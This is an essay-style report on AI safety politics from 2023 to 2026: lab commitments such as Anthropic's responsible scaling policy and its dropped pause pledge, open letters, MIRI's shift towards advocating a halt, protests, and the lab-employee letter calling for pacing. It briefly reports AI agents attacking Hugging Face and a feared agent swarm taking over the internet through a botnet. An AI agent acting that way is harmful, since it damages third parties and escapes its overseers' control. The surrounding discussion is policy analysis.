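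While fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed some nonprofits that had opposed its restructuring. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy group, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand for private messages, including some with legislators. OpenAI answered that it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics, and Encode denied that he funded it. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that this didn't look good and that he might be risking his career by saying so. OpenAI later disbanded his team. Achiam's post shows that an insider can embarrass the company in public, but he wrote it after the subpoenas had gone out.

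### Anthropic and the frontier

Many people in the AI safety community hoped that Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, would study powerful models without speeding up the race to build them. In March 2023 the company said that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to accelerate progress, but this was a narrower promise than staying behind its rivals.

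Some people heard a broader promise from Anthropic. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company had committed not to push the frontier, and offered this as a reason to worry less. By early 2026 Claude was among the strongest models in the world. Habryka, who had also asked employees about the promise, concedes that the evidence for it is mostly private, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic broke its word or whether some of its staff and friends overstated a vague intention. Either way, the company benefited from the belief that it wouldn't push the frontier and did little to correct it.

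In the comments under Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka wrote that in almost every such conversation, Anthropic employees distinguished any vague promise about the frontier from the company's responsible scaling policy. They said the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published that policy in September 2023. It set out tiers of required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Hubinger answered that they were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy.

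Anthropic allowed an exception, which it widened over time. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second, it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent ones, provided it pressed the US government to act. In May 2025, shortly before the third level took effect, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against technically skilled insiders with access to the models.

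Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, went much further. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compared it with the earlier policy for the research group GovAI:

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses if safeguards aren't ready, with an exception for reckless rivals | No pledge to pause |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
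| Protecting models from theft by states | Required at higher levels of ability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that could replace a junior researcher | Anthropic must explain how it has made the risk acceptable | No such duty at this threshold |
| Public reporting | Mostly about individual models | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models |
| Future safety work | Standards for higher levels, partly undefined | A published roadmap of goals that don't bind the company |

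Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year. One of his three main reasons was that Anthropic couldn't meet the higher standards in time without stopping, possibly for years. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed hackers by then. If Anthropic stopped alone, he expected its rivals to treat the pause as an opportunity and to find it easier to raise money and recruit.

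Second, Anthropic was in what he called a "grey zone". It had turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its model's risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in that position might be right but persuade nobody. Karnofsky expected that pausing in the political climate of early 2026 would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist".

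Karnofsky's third reason was that declaring a model dangerous could force a pause, so Anthropic's staff felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it wasn't. He didn't think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself. By his account, a pledge meant to make the company take bad test results seriously was also giving it a motive to avoid them.

Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but said a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He thought responsible scaling policies (RSPs) were meant to make companies work harder on safeguards, test rules that governments could later impose, and build agreement about the risks. A reader quoted one of his earlier reports, which described commitments to delay development "if needed" until safeguards were in place. Karnofsky pointed to a passage about escape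 clauses in the same report, and said he had always expected the policies to work through regulation.

Habryka thought Karnofsky had been consistent and other Anthropic staff had not. He wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was a binding commitment. They had also dismissed his warning that no company could meet the standard for security against state-backed hackers, which Karnofsky now described as out of reach. Another reader pointed out that Karnofsky and Amodei stood to become extremely rich if Anthropic went public. That is a fair reason to want someone else to check Karnofsky's reasons, though it doesn't refute them.

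Williams and Freund did check them, and found that the collective problem was real. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but still thought dropping the pledge made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a Risk Report admitting high risk would attract far less attention than a broken promise or a halt. They also thought Anthropic's argument required it to campaign harder for regulation than it had. Karnofsky agreed with the premise and wrote that it was true that "We can't leave this up to the companies". One reader wished he hadn't buried that sentence two-thirds of the way into a long post.

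### What safety staff can claim

Insiders can point to results. Karnofsky's best example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. To stop novices from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons, the company's researchers built classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for this kind of help. Other staff then had to fit the classifiers into every product, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and persuade the partners who sell Claude to use them too. Karnofsky thinks the work would have stalled without a public commitment, because it needed help from many busy people with other priorities.

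Habryka was less impressed. He believed someone could still jailbreak any model with about ten hours' effort, a minor obstacle for a serious weapons project, though he admitted he had thought about the question for only about five hours. Karnofsky also wasn't sure the defences had been worth all the attention they got. The defences still count as restraint, since Anthropic accepted higher costs and annoyance to customers.

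Publishing also changed behaviour. Anthropic wrote a public report on its ASL-3 safeguards, and Karnofsky says that when colleagues propose weakening one, someone often points out that they would have to explain the change in the next edition. Eleven other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund, and lawmakers drew on these for rules in California, New York and the European Union. Although SB 1047 failed, a voluntary practice that insiders invented became part of later laws, which is the best argument in the record for working inside the labs. Those laws mainly require companies to have and publish such plans, and Karnofsky acknowledges that no regulation close to passing would have forced a pause.

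No lab was known to have stopped a major training run for safety until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI halted its biggest run for a few weeks over Astra's hacking ability. Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't believe any frontier company would pause by a significant amount because of a policy like the RSP. A few weeks may not be significant in his sense, but activists who say companies never stop are now wrong.

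It is harder to say who deserves the credit. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and an incident like that would worry a company's lawyers and customers as well as its safety team. OpenAI also stopped only for a security problem it could fix in weeks, not for the testers' doubts about whether Astra was safe.

Anthropic similarly kept the safeguards it could build without falling behind and dropped the promise that might have required it to stop. Version 3.0 also left out earlier references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing but had never made a formal risk category. Five months later, hacking by AI agents was the danger getting the most attention.

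### Whether these events changed minds

80,000 Hours, which advertises jobs at AI labs to people who want to reduce the risk from AI, showed the clearest change of mind. A critic had complained to its staff about these listings well before OpenAI's troubles of May 2024. In February 2024, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours still wrote that working at a lab could be the best career step for some readers, even in a role unrelated to safety.

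On 3 July, Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that OpenAI had been too manipulative and reckless to deserve 80,000 Hours' free help. The person who runs the job board replied that they had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing an existential catastrophe, and that because of the news stories a month earlier they now listed only its information security and direct safety jobs. But the change was small. 80,000 Hours kept sending people to OpenAI's safety teams, and one reader was amazed that it did so without a warning.

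Kokotajlo and Saunders also said that they had joined OpenAI for the sake of safety and left because they had lost trust in it. Both came to favour outside accountability through regulation and whistleblower protection. Neither letter they signed supported a pause.

In 2026 Hubinger wrote that people should now put less weight on the idea behind RSPs, because it depended on governments turning them into law and this had become extremely unlikely. He denied that this contradicted his 2023 statements, saying he had claimed only that Anthropic's conditions for a pause were clear, not that they wouldn't change. Habryka found this unconvincing, because a company that can rewrite its conditions at any time hasn't committed to much. Another participant told Habryka that his view of RSPs had held up better than their own, and promised to write about how they had been wrong.

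Habryka says he already wanted the community to ask governments for a direct slowdown about three years earlier, when many others preferred company policies and tests for dangerous abilities, so he doesn't count as a convert. Yudkowsky was also already a critic, and wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever put the slightest faith in the RSP. A LessWrong reader asked where he had called it empty in advance, to check the prediction in context, and the same could reasonably be asked of everyone who says they saw this coming.

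One LessWrong commenter said that many people had relied on Anthropic's pledge, including in career decisions, and that dropping it broke a meaningful promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised by how few details he had seen of who promised what and who had relied on it. Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive after studying it, mainly because of the new reports and roadmap.

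Few of these people became activists. One forum user did think that protests against "relatively responsible companies" made sense if those companies lobbied against the regulation that AI safety people wanted, but didn't mention having ever thought otherwise. David Krueger, who joined the protest over OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, may have held his views on extinction long before then. The evidence for a shift towards outside pressure is therefore a handful of personal statements, mostly from people who write on forums. The models were also becoming much more powerful during the same years, so somebody who grew more frightened of AI itself could have lost patience with safety work inside the labs even if every company had kept its word.

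The same disappointment led people to opposite conclusions. Habryka thought the failure of the RSPs showed that the community should have asked for a slowdown from the start. Karnofsky replied that governments had shown far less interest in slowing AI than he had hoped, and that this counted even more heavily against movements demanding a pause now. Habryka said he had never expected much support by this point, and that political interest was about as high as he had predicted in 2023, or slightly higher.

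## Researchers and organisations that came to endorse a halt

In 2023, Habryka wanted the community to ask governments for a slowdown, and some of its members did. Others joined them over the next three years, although they disagreed about how long a halt should last and who would have to stop.

### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated about a week after GPT-4 came out, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key company, and a government moratorium if the companies couldn't arrange the pause quickly.

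During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research would continue, and people could keep using existing models. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute later suggested that the pause could cover training runs above a set amount of computing power. It also conceded that the regulation it wanted would take longer than six months.

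Fortune (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. The Future of Life Institute had collected 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the total later reached 31,810. The institute's sample of prominent signatories included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It also included people from the safety field: Leahy, Soares (then MIRI's executive director), and three DeepMind research scientists, Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar. Nobody in the sample listed OpenAI or Anthropic as their employer.

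Signing the letter didn't imply much agreement with its details. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. The letter then leaked early, and people added false names, including that of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Four AI experts whose work the letter cited expressed concern about it, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

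Soares signed the FLI open letter because he thought it was a step in the right direction, though he didn't think it went far enough. Leahy signed without agreeing with all of it. Yudkowsky was glad that others were signing but refused to sign because he considered a six-month pause far too short. In TIME magazine, he called instead for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. Mowshowitz collected these positions in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* and was pleased that supporters of a slowdown were finally speaking up.

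Mowshowitz expected the pause to achieve very little, because labs could keep gathering data and improving their methods, then train GPT-5 six months later with most of those improvements. He valued the pause as practice, because companies that had cooperated once would find it easier to do so again when the danger was greater. But he disliked that the letter mixed the risk of extinction with concerns about propaganda and lost jobs. The letter also said that labs should develop powerful systems only when confident that their effects would be positive, which he thought came close to a ban. He would have preferred people who wanted a full halt to say so.

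In the LessWrong thread *FLI open letter*, one user wanted the six-month pause but wouldn't sign, because they didn't believe any audit could prove a future AI safe beyond a reasonable doubt. If labs adopted protocols and claimed to meet that standard, the user argued, a signatory who objected would look dishonest for having implied that it could be met. Someone replied that the letter said "at least" six months, so anyone who thought no such protocols existed could sign it as a request for an indefinite pause. The user admitted missing this but, after sleeping on it, still declined, mainly out of distrust of governments after their handling of Covid.

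The reply was right about the wording. But this means one signatory could have wanted a six-month pause and another an indefinite halt, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how much support either had.

Another objection was that OpenAI's lead made the world safer, because a company well ahead of its rivals has room to slow down later, and that a pause would use up six months of that lead. One reader suggested that Anthropic was as capable as OpenAI, but another believed that Anthropic had committed not to advance the state of the art and so mattered less to the race. Anthropic later caught up, so OpenAI's lead shrank even without a pause. Preserving that lead therefore looks like a poor reason to have refused a pause.

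The response on the EA Forum was friendlier. In the comments on Stein-Perlman (2023), *FLI open letter*, Geoffrey Miller wrote that he had signed and that Americans, 4% of the world's population, were imposing the risk on everyone else without their consent. Will Aldred also signed, though he guessed that Musk's rivalry with OpenAI was about a fifth of the reason the letter existed. Musk had registered a company called X.AI on 9 March, two weeks before the letter's date.

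EA Forum users worried mainly about reputation. MaxRa expected politicians to become much more willing to act in the coming years and was wary of losing credibility over a demand that might not be well thought through. Chris Leong thought it was too late for that argument, because the letter was already public and people rarely respond to the same appeal twice.

No lab paused, but the letter helped create at least one organisation, PauseAI US. In her profile on the Future of Life Institute's website, Holly Elmore says she founded it after "the Pause letter" because she saw an approach that nobody was trying.

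### MIRI's turn from research to a halt

MIRI is the most striking case because it had worked on alignment for so long before endorsing a halt. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It began an ambitious new research programme in 2017, but Soares wrote in December 2020 that the programme had "largely failed".

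In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in a strategy update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI (2024) wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems drastically better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) put the likely length of the halt at "a very long time".

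A main reason Bourgon gave was that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of its staff had expected. Most of its researchers answered a poll in autumn 2023, and their median forecast put AGI nine years away, with a mean of 14.6 years.

MIRI had also become more hopeful about politics. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. Hinton and Bengio had begun to warn about the danger, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom).

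That is evidence that people were listening, but much weaker evidence that they would agree to a treaty. Bourgon didn't claim otherwise. He thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. This ranking can justify MIRI's change of direction, but it gives an outsider who is more optimistic about alignment no reason to follow.

MIRI also proposed that governments unwilling to agree to a halt at least build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical controls they would need to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field later. Someone who thinks a pause is premature could support this, since it only preserves the option of halting.

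MIRI did not want to stop AI for ever, and said that never building superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy. But regulators might struggle to tell when it had become safe to continue, so Soares had suggested that researchers work instead on enhancing human intelligence or emulating human brains. He and Yudkowsky thought people should leave alignment to the smarter humans or emulations that resulted, while others at MIRI had more hope for current research.

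Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, dissented in a footnote to the update. She supported a short campaign for regulation but thought that research remained MIRI's greater advantage. She saw a lack of solid technical arguments for government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at the labs, rather than of philosophical arguments for the public. Over the next one to three years, she expected more from influencing the labs than from regulation. That preference looks weaker given how the labs later treated their own commitments, but her point about technical evidence has held up better. In Karnofsky's "grey zone", for example, Anthropic's staff couldn't show whether a model was dangerous, even after months of work.

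A LessWrong reader objected to the pessimism about alignment. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. The reader compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, until Einstein dropped the idea. Alignment might also look hopeless until somebody found better concepts, perhaps within ten years.

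This is a good argument against giving up on research, but a weaker one against a halt. MIRI's researchers thought they had about ten years before AGI, so someone who shares this reader's hopes might still want more time.

Another reader feared that if alignment appeared to make progress, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. A MIRI staff member replied that people should trust the organisation less if it turned out to be wrong about alignment. The staff member also wrote that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" if they did not think alignment would come too late. MIRI's case for a halt therefore rests mainly on a technical forecast, which new research could weaken.

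### Plain speaking and the book

In May 2024, MIRI published a communications strategy under the heading "Shut it Down" (MIRI, 2024). Its communications manager reported that several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and save its credibility. MIRI rejected the advice, partly because many other groups were already following it. Like Leahy and Gabe, the manager claimed that many people at those groups agreed with MIRI in private but gave a weaker version of that view in public.

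MIRI also expected less from compromise than Elmore did. She would have welcomed compulsory testing as a middle position, but MIRI feared that outcome. It expected ordinary bargaining to weaken a strong law until it was ineffective. "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it," the manager wrote. MIRI thought legislators would pass a strong enough law only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill them and their children.

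The two positions rest on different estimates of how much partial measures would help. Elmore's approach can succeed long before anyone agrees to a halt if audits and testing would prevent most catastrophes. But if they would prevent almost none, a compromise could do harm by letting politicians think they had dealt with the problem.

MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, decided not to put resources into protests, though some of its staff took part as individuals. It said that protests didn't suit its strengths and that it was encouraged by other groups' progress. This at least partly answers the LessWrong user who wondered why Yudkowsky wanted AI shut down but wasn't telling people to join PauseAI.

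The strategy included plans for a short book for general readers, and in September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title makes a much stronger claim than most people in the field would. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% has to reject that claim but can still support the book's remedy, an international halt, as Carlsmith did two months later when he joined Anthropic. Supporters of a halt could also disagree about where to work in the meantime.

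### The statement against superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 was far shorter than its 2023 letter. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". By the institute's count, 134,015 people have signed, more than four times as many as signed the letter.

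The institute described the supporters as AI researchers, faith leaders, business pioneers, policymakers, national security staff and actors. This range shows that the idea had spread well beyond the AI safety community, but it also makes the total a poor measure of how many people in that community agreed.

| Call for a halt | What would stop | Who would stop | When work could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
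| Open letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs, voluntarily or by government order | After at least six months |
| MIRI, 2024 | Progress towards smarter-than-human AI | Everyone, under an international agreement | When people understand such systems drastically better and can secure them |
| Statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | With broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
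| Stop the AI Race, 2026 | Development of frontier models | Every major lab, if all the others do the same | Not specified |

The 2025 demand is stricter than the 2023 one in some ways and looser in others. It has no end date, and its first condition would be very hard to meet while AI researchers remain so divided about the risk. Its second condition would let the public keep the ban even if scientists were satisfied, which goes beyond anything MIRI asked for.

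The 2023 letter would have stopped the next large training run, whereas a company could accept the 2025 statement and keep training stronger models as long as it maintained that none of them was close to superintelligence. The statement therefore suits people who fear superintelligence but don't think today's models are dangerous. PauseAI wants to stop the most powerful systems now, and the statement gives it the aim it wants but doesn't specify when to stop.

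### Who marched in 2026

Trazzi wrote that nearly 200 people joined his San Francisco march in March 2026 and called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Some MIRI staff took part, but MIRI's policy is to leave protests to individuals, so their attendance doesn't amount to an endorsement by the organisation.

Reports differ on the size of the next march, on 11 July. Financial Express (2026) put the crowd at about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, which relied on the San Francisco Chronicle, put it at over 200. Turnout may have doubled since the March protest or hardly grown.

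Aleesa Carbo, a student at Johns Hopkins University and a fellow of the Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), was one of the July marchers. MATS trains AI safety researchers, some of whom go on to work at labs such as Anthropic. Carbo said she supported AI's potential but worried about the pace, since even the people who build AI models don't fully understand how they work. She doubted that marches alone were enough and hoped they would lead people to contact their representatives.

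Her reasons would be unremarkable in an AI safety seminar, but she gave them at a march where Trazzi led chants of expletives against Altman and Amodei. One fellow's views can't show what MATS researchers generally think, but her participation shows that the protesters and the people training to influence AI development from within the field were no longer entirely separate groups.

The marchers had different aims. Some had come to protest rents, job cuts or environmental damage, and their signs ranged from "It would be bad to get into an arms race over AI" to "Stop slop". The official demand was easier for safety researchers to accept. Under the agreement Trazzi's group wanted, Chinese labs would stop too, existing systems would stay in use, and researchers would move to alignment or to AI built for narrow purposes. On its website, the group also cited a January interview in which Hassabis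 answered "I think so" when asked about a collective pause. He hadn't made the public commitment the marchers wanted, but his answer made it harder to call their demand absurd.

### Supporting a pause but not PauseAI

The EA Forum survey that one of Elmore's critics cited gives a rough measure of opinion in the community, and it shows that support for some kind of halt was far from fringe on the forum. An immediate halt, either permanent or temporary, had the support of 39% of respondents, and the total rises to 60% with those who wanted a pause only after some event or threshold. The respondents were forum users, not specifically alignment researchers, and people who read the forum closely enough to answer may care more about AI than other effective altruists.

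PauseAI is much less popular than one might expect from those figures. In 2025 a computer science student asked on LessWrong why people who wanted to slow AI down didn't all publicly support the group. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had posted the 2023 letter on the EA Forum, replied that many AI safety people didn't want relatively responsible companies to pause alone, which he said PauseAI advocated. Many did want governments to slow AI down, or to prepare to do so at a critical point, but often didn't think they personally could do much to make this happen.

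The first part of his answer fits Elmore better than it fits PauseAI's international body, which campaigns for a treaty. Protests outside individual labs could easily make it seem otherwise.

Stein-Perlman agreed that pausing AI was more popular than PauseAI. But he doubted that anyone could create a more popular version of the group that still did anything, because any organisation has to choose its priorities, demands and style, and each choice would put off some people who like the general idea. He added that much safety work reduces the risk whether or not AI slows down, and that most people doing it shouldn't switch to campaigning.

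Another participant disputed this last point. They put the chance of doom at 95% to 97% without a slowdown, but their overall estimate was much lower because they thought a slowdown fairly likely. On those estimates, nearly all the chance of survival comes from slowing down, and technical work that assumes no slowdown can do very little to improve the odds. Stein-Perlman's advice makes more sense for people who expect a fair chance of survival with or without a slowdown.

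Michael Dickens found Stein-Perlman's claim about organisations very strange, and asked why it should be practically impossible to pursue any particular version of a policy that has wide support. He thought people who disliked PauseAI should start something they preferred instead of funding nobody. If ten or more groups with somewhat different goals all pushed for a pause, he thought they would be reasonably likely to win some decent policies, even if these weren't his favourites.

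One commenter answered with the example of nuclear weapons, arguing that a universal, effective ban would be wonderful but that any specific agreement might just shift the balance of power. The commenter also thought the many anti-nuclear groups had done a lot of harm, because they managed to stop nuclear power rather than weapons. Someone replied that the world's stock of warheads had fallen to about a sixth of its 1986 peak, but guessed that the collapse of the Soviet Union had done more to cause this than the protesters had.

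By 2026 there were more groups to support. David Krueger, who had joined the protest over OpenAI's Pentagon deal, founded one called Evitable, and ControlAI, MIRI and Stop the AI Race each had their own demands and methods. Researchers who found Elmore's style unbearable could now support a different group. But the comparison with nuclear power is still a fair warning, because the most prominent halt before Congress that year would have stopped the construction of data centres regardless of what the companies planned to run in them.

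## Lab employees who publicly asked for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, 17 days after the second Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help create a way to slow AI down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz called their statement the most important open letter in years.

### What the employees asked for

In "Pacing the Frontier", the employees wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They said society may need more time, but competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone down together. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on technical tools and forms of governance that could "deliberately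 pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The employees' request is close to the "off switch" that MIRI proposed in 2024 for governments that weren't ready to agree to a halt. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the request isn't a call for a stop or a pause.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports 1,134 signatories on the first day. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison wrote about it a few days later. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. He saw almost no signatories from Musk's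 xAI.

The signatories were a small minority of lab employees, but they included some of the most senior people in the industry. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Carlsmith, Hubinger, Shah, Nanda and Phuong also signed, as did Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton, who had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in 2023.

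Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within a day. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing the letter was therefore hardly an act of defiance, although 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names.

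One reader of Mowshowitz's post thought employee letters work when they pressure management, as the OpenAI staff letter to bring back Altman did, and expected this one to fail because it was aimed at government policy instead. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said such letters were very useful because they helped officials justify acting.

The signatories had widely different views on a slowdown, and seventy of them added public comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. His colleague Grace Atwood wrote that slowing down should mean moving effort into safety research, not doing less research. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he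 would rather have a careful plan than one improvised in a crisis. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option of a slowdown, but it does little to show how many would use that option now.

In their 2023 argument about honesty, Leahy and Gabe said that private agreement is useless if everyone thinks they are alone. Two people from the group they were criticising later gave a similar reason for speaking up. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people at labs in both America and China saw that the others also wanted to slow down.

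### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee and resigned on 8 September. He had moved there from OpenAI earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He told the Wall Street Journal that he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but had come to believe that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown, according to a Greek article in Reporter.gr, *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

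In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translated into Turkish, Coxon tried to explain why people who fear AI keep building it. He thought that many at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed the danger, and that people at Anthropic understood it but felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He considered this an arrogant gamble for a private company to take. His criticism resembles Elmore's attack on the "Anthropic defense", except that Coxon had worked there and didn't question his colleagues' motives.

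Coxon quit, but he urged researchers at the labs to "call for different conditions", as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports. Protesters outside OpenAI had instead chanted "Quit your job!" Coxon thought the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American labs more feasible, but that preventing a global race might require greater sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Such a ban would effectively be a pause, and it goes well beyond the letter he had signed six weeks earlier.

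Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

### Amodei's three steps

Days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly a swarm of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

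Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, permanent access like that of employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
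3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, which was to let evaluators in. Evaluators can tell outsiders how fast and how carefully a company is moving, but their access doesn't slow the company down. The steps that would slow it down depend on rivals and governments.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Hassabis also expressed support.

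Governments were less welcoming. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei had insisted that a slowdown not let China overtake America. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also backed restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These restrictions may protect the lead that allows America to slow down without being overtaken, but they make China less likely to join a slowdown.

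Amodei also wrote that a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense", because studying the weak models of the time to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Belrose had made a similar argument against a pause at the time, but Amodei used it to explain why slowing down had since become worthwhile. He asked what anyone would have done with the extra time. One possible answer is to build the tools for slowing AI development, which the letter he had signed in July says the world lacks. Governments could have started on many of those tools in 2023, whether or not the models of the day were worth studying.

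### How "pace" differs from "pause"

The insiders and the protesters both wanted agreements that stop labs from racing each other, but they would have agreed to quite different things.

| Demand | What it restricts | When it starts | How long it lasts | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing yet | Work on the tools starts now; governments use them only if needed | Not specified | Not specified, beyond an international effort with US support |
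| Amodei, September | How fast models become more capable; training continues | Now | As long as safety work needs to keep up | Evaluators inside companies, then industry agreements and governments |
| PauseAI | Development of the most powerful systems | When countries agree on a treaty | Until binding international safety standards exist | Governments, under the treaty |
| Stop the AI Race | Frontier development at every major lab | When every other major lab credibly does the same | Not specified | Each chief executive's public commitment |

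These demands all differ from the conditional pauses of 2023, which would have begun when a test found a dangerous ability. The letter leaves the trigger to be decided later. The pauses sought by PauseAI and Stop the AI Race would start as soon as enough other parties agreed. Amodei's version applies to every new model and requires the company to take "adequate time" to make it safe.

The proposals differ mainly in what happens if nobody can agree that a model is safe. Under a treaty like PauseAI's, development stays paused until it meets the agreed standards. Under Amodei's plan, development continues while people argue over whether a company has taken long enough. Elmore had hoped that a demand to pause would shift the burden of proof to developers, but pacing shifts only part of it.

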